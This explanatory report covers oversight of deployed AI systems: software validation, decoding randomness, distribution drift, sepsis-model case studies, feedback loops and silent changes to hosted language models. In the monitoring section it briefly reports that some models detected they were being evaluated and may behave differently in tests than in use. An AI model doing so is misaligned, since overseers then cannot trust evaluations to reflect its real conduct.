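# Governing AI Systems After Release: Drift, Monitoring, Hallucination and Bias Amplification

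## How does a learning system differ from ordinary software as something to oversee?

A learning system is software whose developers fit its behaviour to data instead of writing out rules. To build a bank's fraud detector, for example, developers give an algorithm several million past payments, each labelled legitimate or fraudulent, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. Software that reads medical scans is built in broadly the same way, as are the large language models behind chatbots. The company that builds or supplies such a system is its provider. The organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or bank, is its deployer, and sometimes one company is both.

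Whoever is responsible for a system wants to know whether it works and whether it will still work next year. Over decades, engineers have developed methods for checking this in deterministic software, whose written rules give the same output for the same input and state. Only some of those methods carry over to learning systems.

### How engineers assure deterministic software

One example of ordinary software is the program in a hospital infusion pump that computes a dose from a patient's weight. Somebody first writes a specification of what the program must do: multiply the weight by the prescribed rate, round to one decimal place, and refuse any weight under 2 kg. Testers then derive cases from the specification and fix the right answer to each in advance, so the program either passes or fails each test. For example, a 70 kg patient at 0.5 mg per kg must get 35.0 mg, and an entry of 1.5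 kg must be refused.

*General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for makers of medical devices, gives a full account of the method. A later FDA guidance replaced its section on production and quality-system software and supplements the rest. FDA considers the expected result essential to a test case because it lets testers judge the actual result objectively. Testers start with single modules, then test the connections between them, and then test the whole product. They base some test cases on the specification and others on the structure of the code, for example so that every branch runs at least once.

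Once the maker approves a version, it becomes the baseline, and version control records every later edit. After any change, even a small one, the software may no longer be valid. Developers therefore work out which parts the change could affect, then do regression testing, in which they rerun tests the program passed before and compare the new results with the old ones.

All of this works because software that passes a test will pass it again if nothing has changed. If 70 kg gave 35.0 on Monday, the same code in the same state gives 35.0 on Friday. The FDA points out that software does not wear out, and that it may even improve with age as developers find and remove hidden defects.

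### What fails to carry over

The first difference is that nobody can fully specify what a learning system should do. Nobody can write down the rule that separates a photograph of a malignant mole from one of a benign mole, and if somebody could, there would be little reason to train a model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, makes the general point that machine learning is needed in exactly those cases where developers cannot express the desired behaviour in software logic without relying on external data. A team can still specify a good deal around the model, such as response times and file formats, but the central requirement exists only as a set of examples, each labelled with the correct answer.

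Testers can still write down the expected answer for each test case, but one wrong answer no longer proves the system defective, because some wrong answers are expected. The requirement therefore becomes a rate with a threshold. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, writes such a requirement as an evaluation dataset, a set of quality measures and a limit for each measure; a system is acceptable if it meets every limit. For example, a mole classifier might have to catch 95% of malignant moles while flagging no more than 20% of benign ones. The team has to agree on these figures before the test. Some teams fill in the expected results after watching the model perform. The compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari, in Med Device Online's *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still*, objects that these teams are recording what the model does rather than testing it.

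A model's success rate also depends on the patients it is tested on and the cameras used to photograph them. Ordinary software that multiplies 70 by 0.5 gets 35 in every hospital, but a classifier that catches 95% of malignant moles in one clinic may catch 80% in another whose patients have darker skin.

Engineers try to build ordinary software from separate parts, so that changing one part doesn't affect the others. A fitted model lacks this separation because the algorithm adjusts the weight on each input based on all the others. Suppose a fraud model uses the amount, country and time of a payment, and the bank adds device type. After refitting, the weight on country drops because device type carries some of the same information, and even some payments from ordinary devices get new verdicts. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and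 applied it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

Improving one part of a learning system can make the whole system worse. If an input signal has always been miscalibrated, the model has probably been fitted to the error, and an unannounced correction upstream will distort its outputs. Where several models vote, making one more accurate can make the group less accurate if its remaining mistakes now coincide more often with those of the others. Sculley and colleagues argued from engineering experience and did not count how often such things happen, but the mechanism follows from how fitting works. With ordinary code, developers can often work out which parts a change might affect and limit regression testing to those. Refitting a model can usually affect any part of its behavior, so limited testing is less reliable.

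### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People call learning systems probabilistic in two senses, and these need separating.

A mole classifier may give the same verdict on the same photograph every time and still be wrong on 5% of photographs. Here, chance enters through which patient comes in. A chatbot usually adds a second source of chance because it generates its answers partly at random, so the same question can get different replies.

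Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out how the drawing works. A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a score *z* for each token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is a setting called the temperature. A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Computing the scores is arithmetic and always gives the same result under fixed conditions. The randomness enters when the decoder draws a token according to the probabilities.

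Their toy example is a customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. The steps' scores are fixed at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, respectively. At a temperature of 1, the agent looks up the order 64% of the time and denies the request 2% of the time. At 0.5 the figures are 87% and 0.1%, and at 2 they are 45% and 8%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of choosing the top-scoring token approaches 100%. Greedy decoding, which always takes that token, uses no randomness.

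Setting the temperature to zero does not fix error in the first sense. If the top-scoring step is wrong for this customer, a greedy decoder makes the agent wrong on every run. The two senses also require different tests. Testers need many cases in either setting, but one run of each is enough only if the model always repeats itself. A sampling model needs repeated runs, because a system that fails on a question one time in ten will pass a single trial nine times in ten. For the same reason, a user's complaint may be accurate even though nobody can reproduce it.

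### Why identical requests differ with sampling switched off

Hosted language models often give different answers to identical requests, even at temperature zero. The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The resulting differences in a model's scores are usually tiny and harmless. Occasionally, though, two candidate tokens are almost tied, and rounding changes which one ranks higher. The model then picks a different token, and the rest of the text follows from it.

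*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the best explanation so far of why the order of addition varies between identical requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest routines split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the answer one user gets depends slightly on how busy the server is. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the routines to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a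 smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

A model's accuracy can also vary with the hardware and batch size used to run it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format bfloat16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point.

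Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation in results to the order in which parallel threads happen to run on the processor. Thinking Machines disputes this. In a simple test that supports its view, the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one processor, gives results identical to the last bit. Both agree that rounding is the root cause, and the factors Yuan and colleagues varied, batch size and hardware, fit the Thinking Machines explanation reasonably well.

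A deployer who rents a model over the internet controls none of this. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks and found that the probabilities of its possible next tokens fluctuated around their averages throughout. Agents, which call tools and act on the results, also vary when a database entry changes between two runs or a web page times out. Hydari and Iqbal note that no setting on the model can prevent this.

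### What 300 clean tests are worth

Suppose a deployer tries an assistant on 300 test cases and finds no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

After 300 tests without an error, the deployer can say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails in no more than about 1% of cases. At a million uses a day, that allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 300 tests are too few to show it. When every test passes, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Ruling out more than one failure a day at this volume would therefore take about three million cases without an error, each with a trusted label.

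Even the 1% holds only while real cases resemble those in the test, because the calculation treats the 300 as random draws from real use. Suppose all 300 were in English, but a tenth of users write in Spanish and the assistant fails on a fifth of their requests. It would then fail 20,000 times a day on those requests, and the test result would have been the same. The resemblance can also fade after release through drift, meaning a change in the inputs, the correct answers or the system's own behaviour.

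According to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, a main reason to measure systems in use is that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real interactions. They also mention that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in tests than in use.

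### Doesn't ordinary software fail like this too?

A software engineer could fairly object that this comparison makes ordinary software look easier to oversee than it is. FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from between 1992 and 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, the defect came from a change made after the product was already in distribution. FDA also warns that a small local change can have large effects elsewhere in a program, that only the simplest programs can be tested on every input, and that software fails without advance warning. Sculley and colleagues write that the trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code still in its system. Ordinary software is monitored after release too, and Rao and colleagues date the industry's convergence on quality assurance across a product's whole life to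 about 2008. FDA also describes testing software with large numbers of random inputs drawn from a profile of expected use, the procedure that the 300-case calculation assumes.

Most of this objection stands. Ordinary software and learning systems differ in degree, both in how local changes cause distant effects and in how much their output varies. In ordinary code, distant effects are accidents that good design can limit, while in a fitted model they are the normal result of fitting. Ordinary programs that depend on clocks or network timing also vary in their output, and a sampling model repeats itself exactly if engineers fix the random numbers and the computing conditions. Both kinds of system need monitoring, though Rao and colleagues think the older tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems require.

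Learning systems differ in kind from ordinary software in what counts as a failure. If the infusion pump delivers 36 mg instead of 35, it has violated its specification, and a programmer can find the faulty line and correct the error for every patient. When the mole classifier misses a melanoma, there may be no faulty line to correct, and the miss may fall within the error rate the team agreed to. If the team accepted that the classifier would miss 5% of melanomas, only a count over many labelled cases can show whether it is still within that limit.

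For the same reason, it is harder to tell when a fitted model has gone out of date. A payroll program also becomes wrong when tax rates change, but an accountant can compare the new rates with the code and see the mismatch. In practice, nobody can check a fitted model's millions of numbers that way. Bhandari describes a system whose service log looks normal and whose outputs arrive at the usual rate and with the usual confidence, while the share of right answers falls.

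### From design to retirement

The FDA expects a maker to manage software through planning, requirements, design, coding, testing, installation, operation, maintenance and retirement. A learning system goes through similar stages, but the work in them is different. At the design stage, a team decides what the system is for and which error rates are tolerable, and it ought to ask whether written rules would do the job. It then collects and labels data, fits the model, and evaluates it on cases not used in the fitting. The team may release the system to a small share of users first. From then on, the deployer needs post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring the system and its effects during real use. Depending on the results, the team can return to the data or the model, and it then has to evaluate the changed system again.

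Alenezi describes this as three loops running at different speeds, in which programmers revise the code in regular cycles, data arrive on no fixed schedule, and the team refits the model when results slip or the business changes. To reproduce any past behaviour, the team needs to record the code, data, model weights, any prompt and the computing environment together. In this view, maintenance continues throughout the system's use instead of being a final phase, because a system that met its limits at release has to keep meeting them as the cases around it change.

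Before retiring a model, the deployer has to find out what else depends on it. A model's outputs tend to end up in files and logs where other teams find them useful. Sculley and colleagues warn of "undeclared consumers", systems that use a model's predictions without its owners' knowledge.

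## Why does a system that passed its tests get worse in use?

A risk score or classifier is fitted to past cases, each with a set of inputs, X, and an outcome, Y. For a hospital's sepsis alarm, X might be a patient's age, temperature and blood results, and Y whether the patient went on to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is, P(Y) how common the outcome is, and P(Y|X) how likely the outcome is for a patient with given inputs. If P(X) and P(Y|X) both stay as they were in the test, a fixed model keeps the same error rate, apart from luck. So when a fixed model really does get worse, the cases have changed. (A provider can also replace the model behind a hosted service, which is a different problem.)

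### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Suppose a lender starts advertising to students. Its applicants are now younger, but a 22-year-old with a given income and given debts is as likely to repay as last year. This does no harm if the model was good on young applicants. If its training data included few of them, its errors on them now contribute more to its overall error rate.

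In label shift, how common each outcome is, P(Y), changes while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X|Y), stay the same. Flu causes the same cough and fever in January as in July, but far more people have it in January.

In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, which means the same input now has a different correct answer. A three-bedroom house may sell for much more than an identical one did five years ago, so a model fitted to the old sales would undervalue it.

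The categories overlap a little. A feverish patient is more likely to have flu in January, so label shift also changes P(Y|X). Treating label shift separately is still useful because, if the symptoms of flu have not changed, a team can correct the model for the new flu rate without refitting it.

Label shift can ruin an alarm even though the model's ability to tell sick from healthy has not changed. Take a test with 80% sensitivity, meaning it catches 80% of positive cases, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of negative ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, it raises 160 correct alarms and 80 false ones, so 67% of its alarms are correct. If only 50 of the next 1,000 are ill, it raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and 30% are correct. For a share π of positive cases, the formula is:

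share of alarms correct = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Overall accuracy rises in this example, from 88% to 89.5%, because the test is better at identifying healthy people than ill ones. A manager who watches only accuracy would think the test had improved, even though most of the alarms nurses answer are now false.

A model can get worse because patient data is measured or recorded differently, even if the patients haven't changed. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists changes in coding practice and laboratory equipment among the causes of degradation. If a new blood analyser reads 5% higher than the old one, the model's inputs shift, and a given reading no longer indicates the same risk.

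### When a prediction changes what it predicts

People also change their behavior in response to models. *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an admissions algorithm that relies heavily on SAT scores. Once applicants notice, they put more effort into the SAT, and the scores the algorithm receives change.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. In their main example, a bank judges a customer risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the research since then, treats performativity as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. It is a cause of the shifts above rather than a fourth kind of shift.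 In the SAT example, the applicants change P(X), and in the bank example, the interest rate changes P(Y|X).

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Ordinary fitting minimises error on a fixed distribution, but here the distribution changes with the model. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the cases its own use produces, so refitting it on those cases gives the same model.

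Their toy example, a biased coin, can be recast as lending. Suppose the default rate in one group of borrowers is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the bank's forecast exceeds 50%. When the bank forecasts 70% and sets its interest rate accordingly, 74% default. It refits the model and forecasts 74%, and 74.8% default. With further refits, the forecast and the default rate converge at 75%. The forecast for this group is then exactly right, but more of its members default than before the bank used the model.

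Retraining does not always settle like this. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the cases. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Their framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same cases, so it leaves out drift from other sources.

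### Poor from the first day

The Epic Sepsis Model is probably the best-known disappointment among deployed medical models, but the main evidence against it does not show drift. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The study found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations.

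The gap came largely from different definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing records to identify sepsis cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so a sepsis prediction made after an antibiotic order may mostly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

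Performance also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Sepsis may be harder to pick out among very sick people.

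Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, starting as soon as each system switched to it. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, which ran silently on the same patients. These figures cannot show whether the first version had got worse since 2019, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

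Even the better model raised mostly false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 26% came from Oregon Health & Science University, where specificity was 88% and 6.4% of the encounters analysed involved sepsis. If the sepsis rate there had been 1.8%, as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, the formula above gives about 8% instead of 26%. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems, so a threshold copied from another hospital could have been badly wrong on the first day.

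### Sudden breaks

COVID-19 changed the mix of hospital patients within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the first Epic model's alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before that case to 21% three weeks after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

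Part of this rise came from a smaller denominator. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, which cut patient numbers by 35% and left those who remained sicker on average. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were deteriorating. The study therefore shows a sudden change in inputs and workload, but not that the model had become worse at ranking patients.

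### Do all models decay?

The most often quoted figure for gradual decay comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of dataset and model type it tested. The researchers fitted four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each pair, they simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they trained a model on one year of data, let it age for a random number of days, and divided its error at that age by its error when new.

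Some models worsened slowly, while others did well for about a year and then failed abruptly. In some, the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew. On one weather dataset, a neural network failed after a year of good forecasts, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout.

Vela and colleagues conclude that models "age" in a way that drift in the data cannot fully explain. That goes too far if drift means any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, because a fixed model's expected error cannot rise while that distribution stays the same. Their results do show that a chart of the data may show little change even though something the model relies on has shifted, and that some models are much more sensitive to this than others. The 91% figure also calls for caution. It comes from simulations on historical data, Vela and colleagues do not say how large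 a rise in error counted as degradation, and the other 9% of pairs did not degrade.

Newer medical studies found slower decline, at least in how well models rank patients by risk. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained a separate mortality model on each year's admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The model trained on 2008 data had an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the one trained on 2017 data. The model trained on 2013 data had the highest AUC, at 0.881.

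*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes how a hospital connected its live records to a model that predicts death after surgery. The model's AUC fell by a modest but statistically significant amount. This drop may not mean the model got worse, since the original training data included outpatients and the live test covered only inpatients.

A model's AUC can remain stable while its predicted risks become inaccurate, because AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. If every patient's predicted risk is five points too high, the ranking stays the same. Calibration is a separate measure of how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies.

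In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that a model's bed forecasts got worse even though its AUC did not. They trained the model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 at one hospital in Western Australia, then ran it on the records of 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The average AUC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 in the original data. But the hospital would want such a model to forecast how many beds it needs, and the average daily error in that forecast rose from almost zero to 7.4 beds. With about 208 visits a day, an error of 3.6 percentage points in each patient's predicted chance of admission, always in the same direction, is enough to cause this. The worst quarter was in early 2022, during the state's first large COVID-19 wave. Retraining every six months cut the average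 error to 4.0 beds, and retraining every three months did no better.

Not all models decay. Some perform steadily for years on the measure their owners track, and a model can continue to rank cases equally well while its predicted probabilities drift.

Evidence from deployed credit and fraud models is much harder to find. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) found natural drift in 1.37 million loans made over 11 years, but the analysis was offline. The paper reports that correct answers take 30 to 180 days to arrive in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Without some indirect sign of drift, a lender can therefore use a bad model for a year or more before finding out.

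### How a good model comes to look wrong

Hospitals use risk scores to prevent the events the scores predict. If a model warns of dangerously low blood pressure and doctors give fluids in time, the blood pressure never drops, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe such a model as a victim of its own success in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

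The effect can be large. Suppose the earlier test, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, is used on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would deteriorate without help. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment works for three quarters of the flagged patients who would have deteriorated.

| What the records show | Nobody acts on alarms | Doctors act on alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 200 | 80 |
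| Alarms followed by deterioration | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 240 (17%) |
| Deteriorating patients whom the model had flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Patients without an alarm who stay well | 720 of 760 (95%) | 720 of 760 (95%) |

The model is the same in both columns, and in the second it has spared 120 patients. Someone judging it only by the records would conclude that its performance had collapsed. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations. When a model's alarms raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct alarms was about 65% below its true value.

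They also derive a correction that adds back the harm prevented per alarm, which here is 120 out of 240, or 50 points, and so recovers the original 67%. Nobody observes the 120 prevented cases, so a hospital has to estimate their number from how well the treatment works. That estimate is right only if the records capture everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which no data can confirm. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, but the Epic model produces a new score every 15 minutes. A hospital could instead hide the score for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them, but once doctors rely on a score, hiding it may put those patients at risk.

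The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In their 2026 validation of the Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt the orders that led to it being counted as correct. They think this effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the newer version and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the older one.

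### Why retraining can make things worse

Suppose the hospital in the table refits its model on last year's records. Only 17% of patients who fit the alarm pattern deteriorated that year, so the new model gives such patients a risk of 17%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the model no longer raises an alarm for them. Doctors then no longer give these patients early treatment, and the share who deteriorate returns to 67%. The next refit would bring the alarms back, but only after a year of avoidable harm.

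Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this "naive updating" in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that replacing a score that already guides treatment leads to miscalibration, and that results can worsen even as the fitting procedure improves. The problem came up in practice when Scotland's health service updated a score for the risk of emergency admission. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see the previous version and act on it.

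This also limits what we can conclude about retraining from the Australian result. Williams and colleagues used records from a hospital where the model had never influenced care, so their retrained versions learned from outcomes the model had not altered.

If doctors use a model's score to withhold treatment, retraining the model can entrench a mistake. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves a heart-lung machine for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine and they die. After retraining, the model predicts 0%. Even if the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will contain no evidence of it, because these patients are never put on the machine. Such feedback loops can also widen gaps between groups of people.

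Ordinary accuracy checks may miss this. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that used to offer radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now offers it only to those whom a model expects to live longest. Those patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, and its AUC goes up. If doctors had previously treated nobody and now gave an effective treatment to high-risk patients, the AUC would go down even though patients did better. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. In that case, interpreting a change in AUC as harm or benefit requires knowing how doctors treated patients before and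 how they now use the score.

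## How can a hosted language model change without its users knowing?

Most people use large language models over the internet. The model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider can change it at any time, on purpose or by accident, without changing its name. A model that runs on a hospital's own computers, by contrast, stays the same until somebody there replaces it.

### What one name covers

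Some people use a hosted model through a finished product, such as the ChatGPT app or Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Others write software that sends requests to the provider's servers through an application programming interface (API). Either way, the reply depends on several layers besides the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Each layer below has changed at least once since 2025 while the model or product kept its name.

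| Layer | What it does | A documented change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how likely each next token is | OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user's message | Anthropic limited the length of replies, April 2026 |
| Reasoning setting | Controls how much the model works through before answering | Anthropic lowered the default, March 2026 |
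| Memory handling | Selects which earlier parts of a conversation the model receives | A bug deleted earlier reasoning, March 2026 |
| Routing | Sends each request to one of many servers | An error sent requests to the wrong servers, August 2025 |
| Serving software | Runs the calculation and draws the tokens | A bug dropped the likeliest token, August 2025 |

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) adds hardware and quantization to this list. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The usual checks on whether a service is running and how fast it responds can miss any of these changes.

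### Three bugs at once in August 2025

The most detailed public account of accidental change is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

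The harm was uneven. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so one user could get a string of poor replies while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18%.

The second bug began on 25 August. A faulty configuration on the Google chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic found the cause and reversed the change on 2 September.

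The third bug came from an attempted repair. Claude models are too large for one chip, so several chips together calculate which tokens are most likely. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and the mismatch occasionally removed the most likely token from the candidates. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they released what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. With some combinations of batch size and model set-up, a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens could pick entirely the wrong ones. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run just before or whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

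### Three product changes in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code got worse while Anthropic's API worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had waited so long for answers that the screen seemed frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it explained the change in a notice in the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

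On 26 March, engineers tried to make it faster and cheaper to resume an old session. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so at each turn the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with almost no record of its reasons, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also forced the servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept in temporary storage, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

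On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers ran a broader set of evaluations only while investigating the complaints, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

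### Why it took weeks to notice

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average. If all of the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had failed, Sonnet 4's overall success rate would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. The actual effect on test scores was smaller, partly because, as Anthropic notes, Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In 2026, the company missed the 3% drop before release because its pre-release tests did not include the evaluation that later revealed it.

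Staff who use a product every day can catch bugs that tests miss, but many Anthropic employees were using a different version of Claude Code built for trying out new features. Two unrelated experiments also hid the memory bug. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the product displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

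Privacy rules slowed the 2025 investigation. To protect users, Anthropic restricts engineers' access to customers' conversations, especially those that customers have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not look at the exchanges in which something had gone wrong. The bugs were also harder to diagnose because they overlapped and each produced different symptoms for different people. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them with that day's seemingly routine server change.

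After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Those evaluations might not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in the product rather than the servers. Its newer promises include having more staff use the public version, testing every system prompt change on each model, and releasing risky changes gradually.

Many customers suspected instead that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was rationing it, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure but denied ever degrading its models on purpose. The technical details it published fit its explanation. Still, all three 2026 changes were meant to make Claude Code faster or its replies shorter, and customers cannot tell a company's motives from the replies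 they get.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

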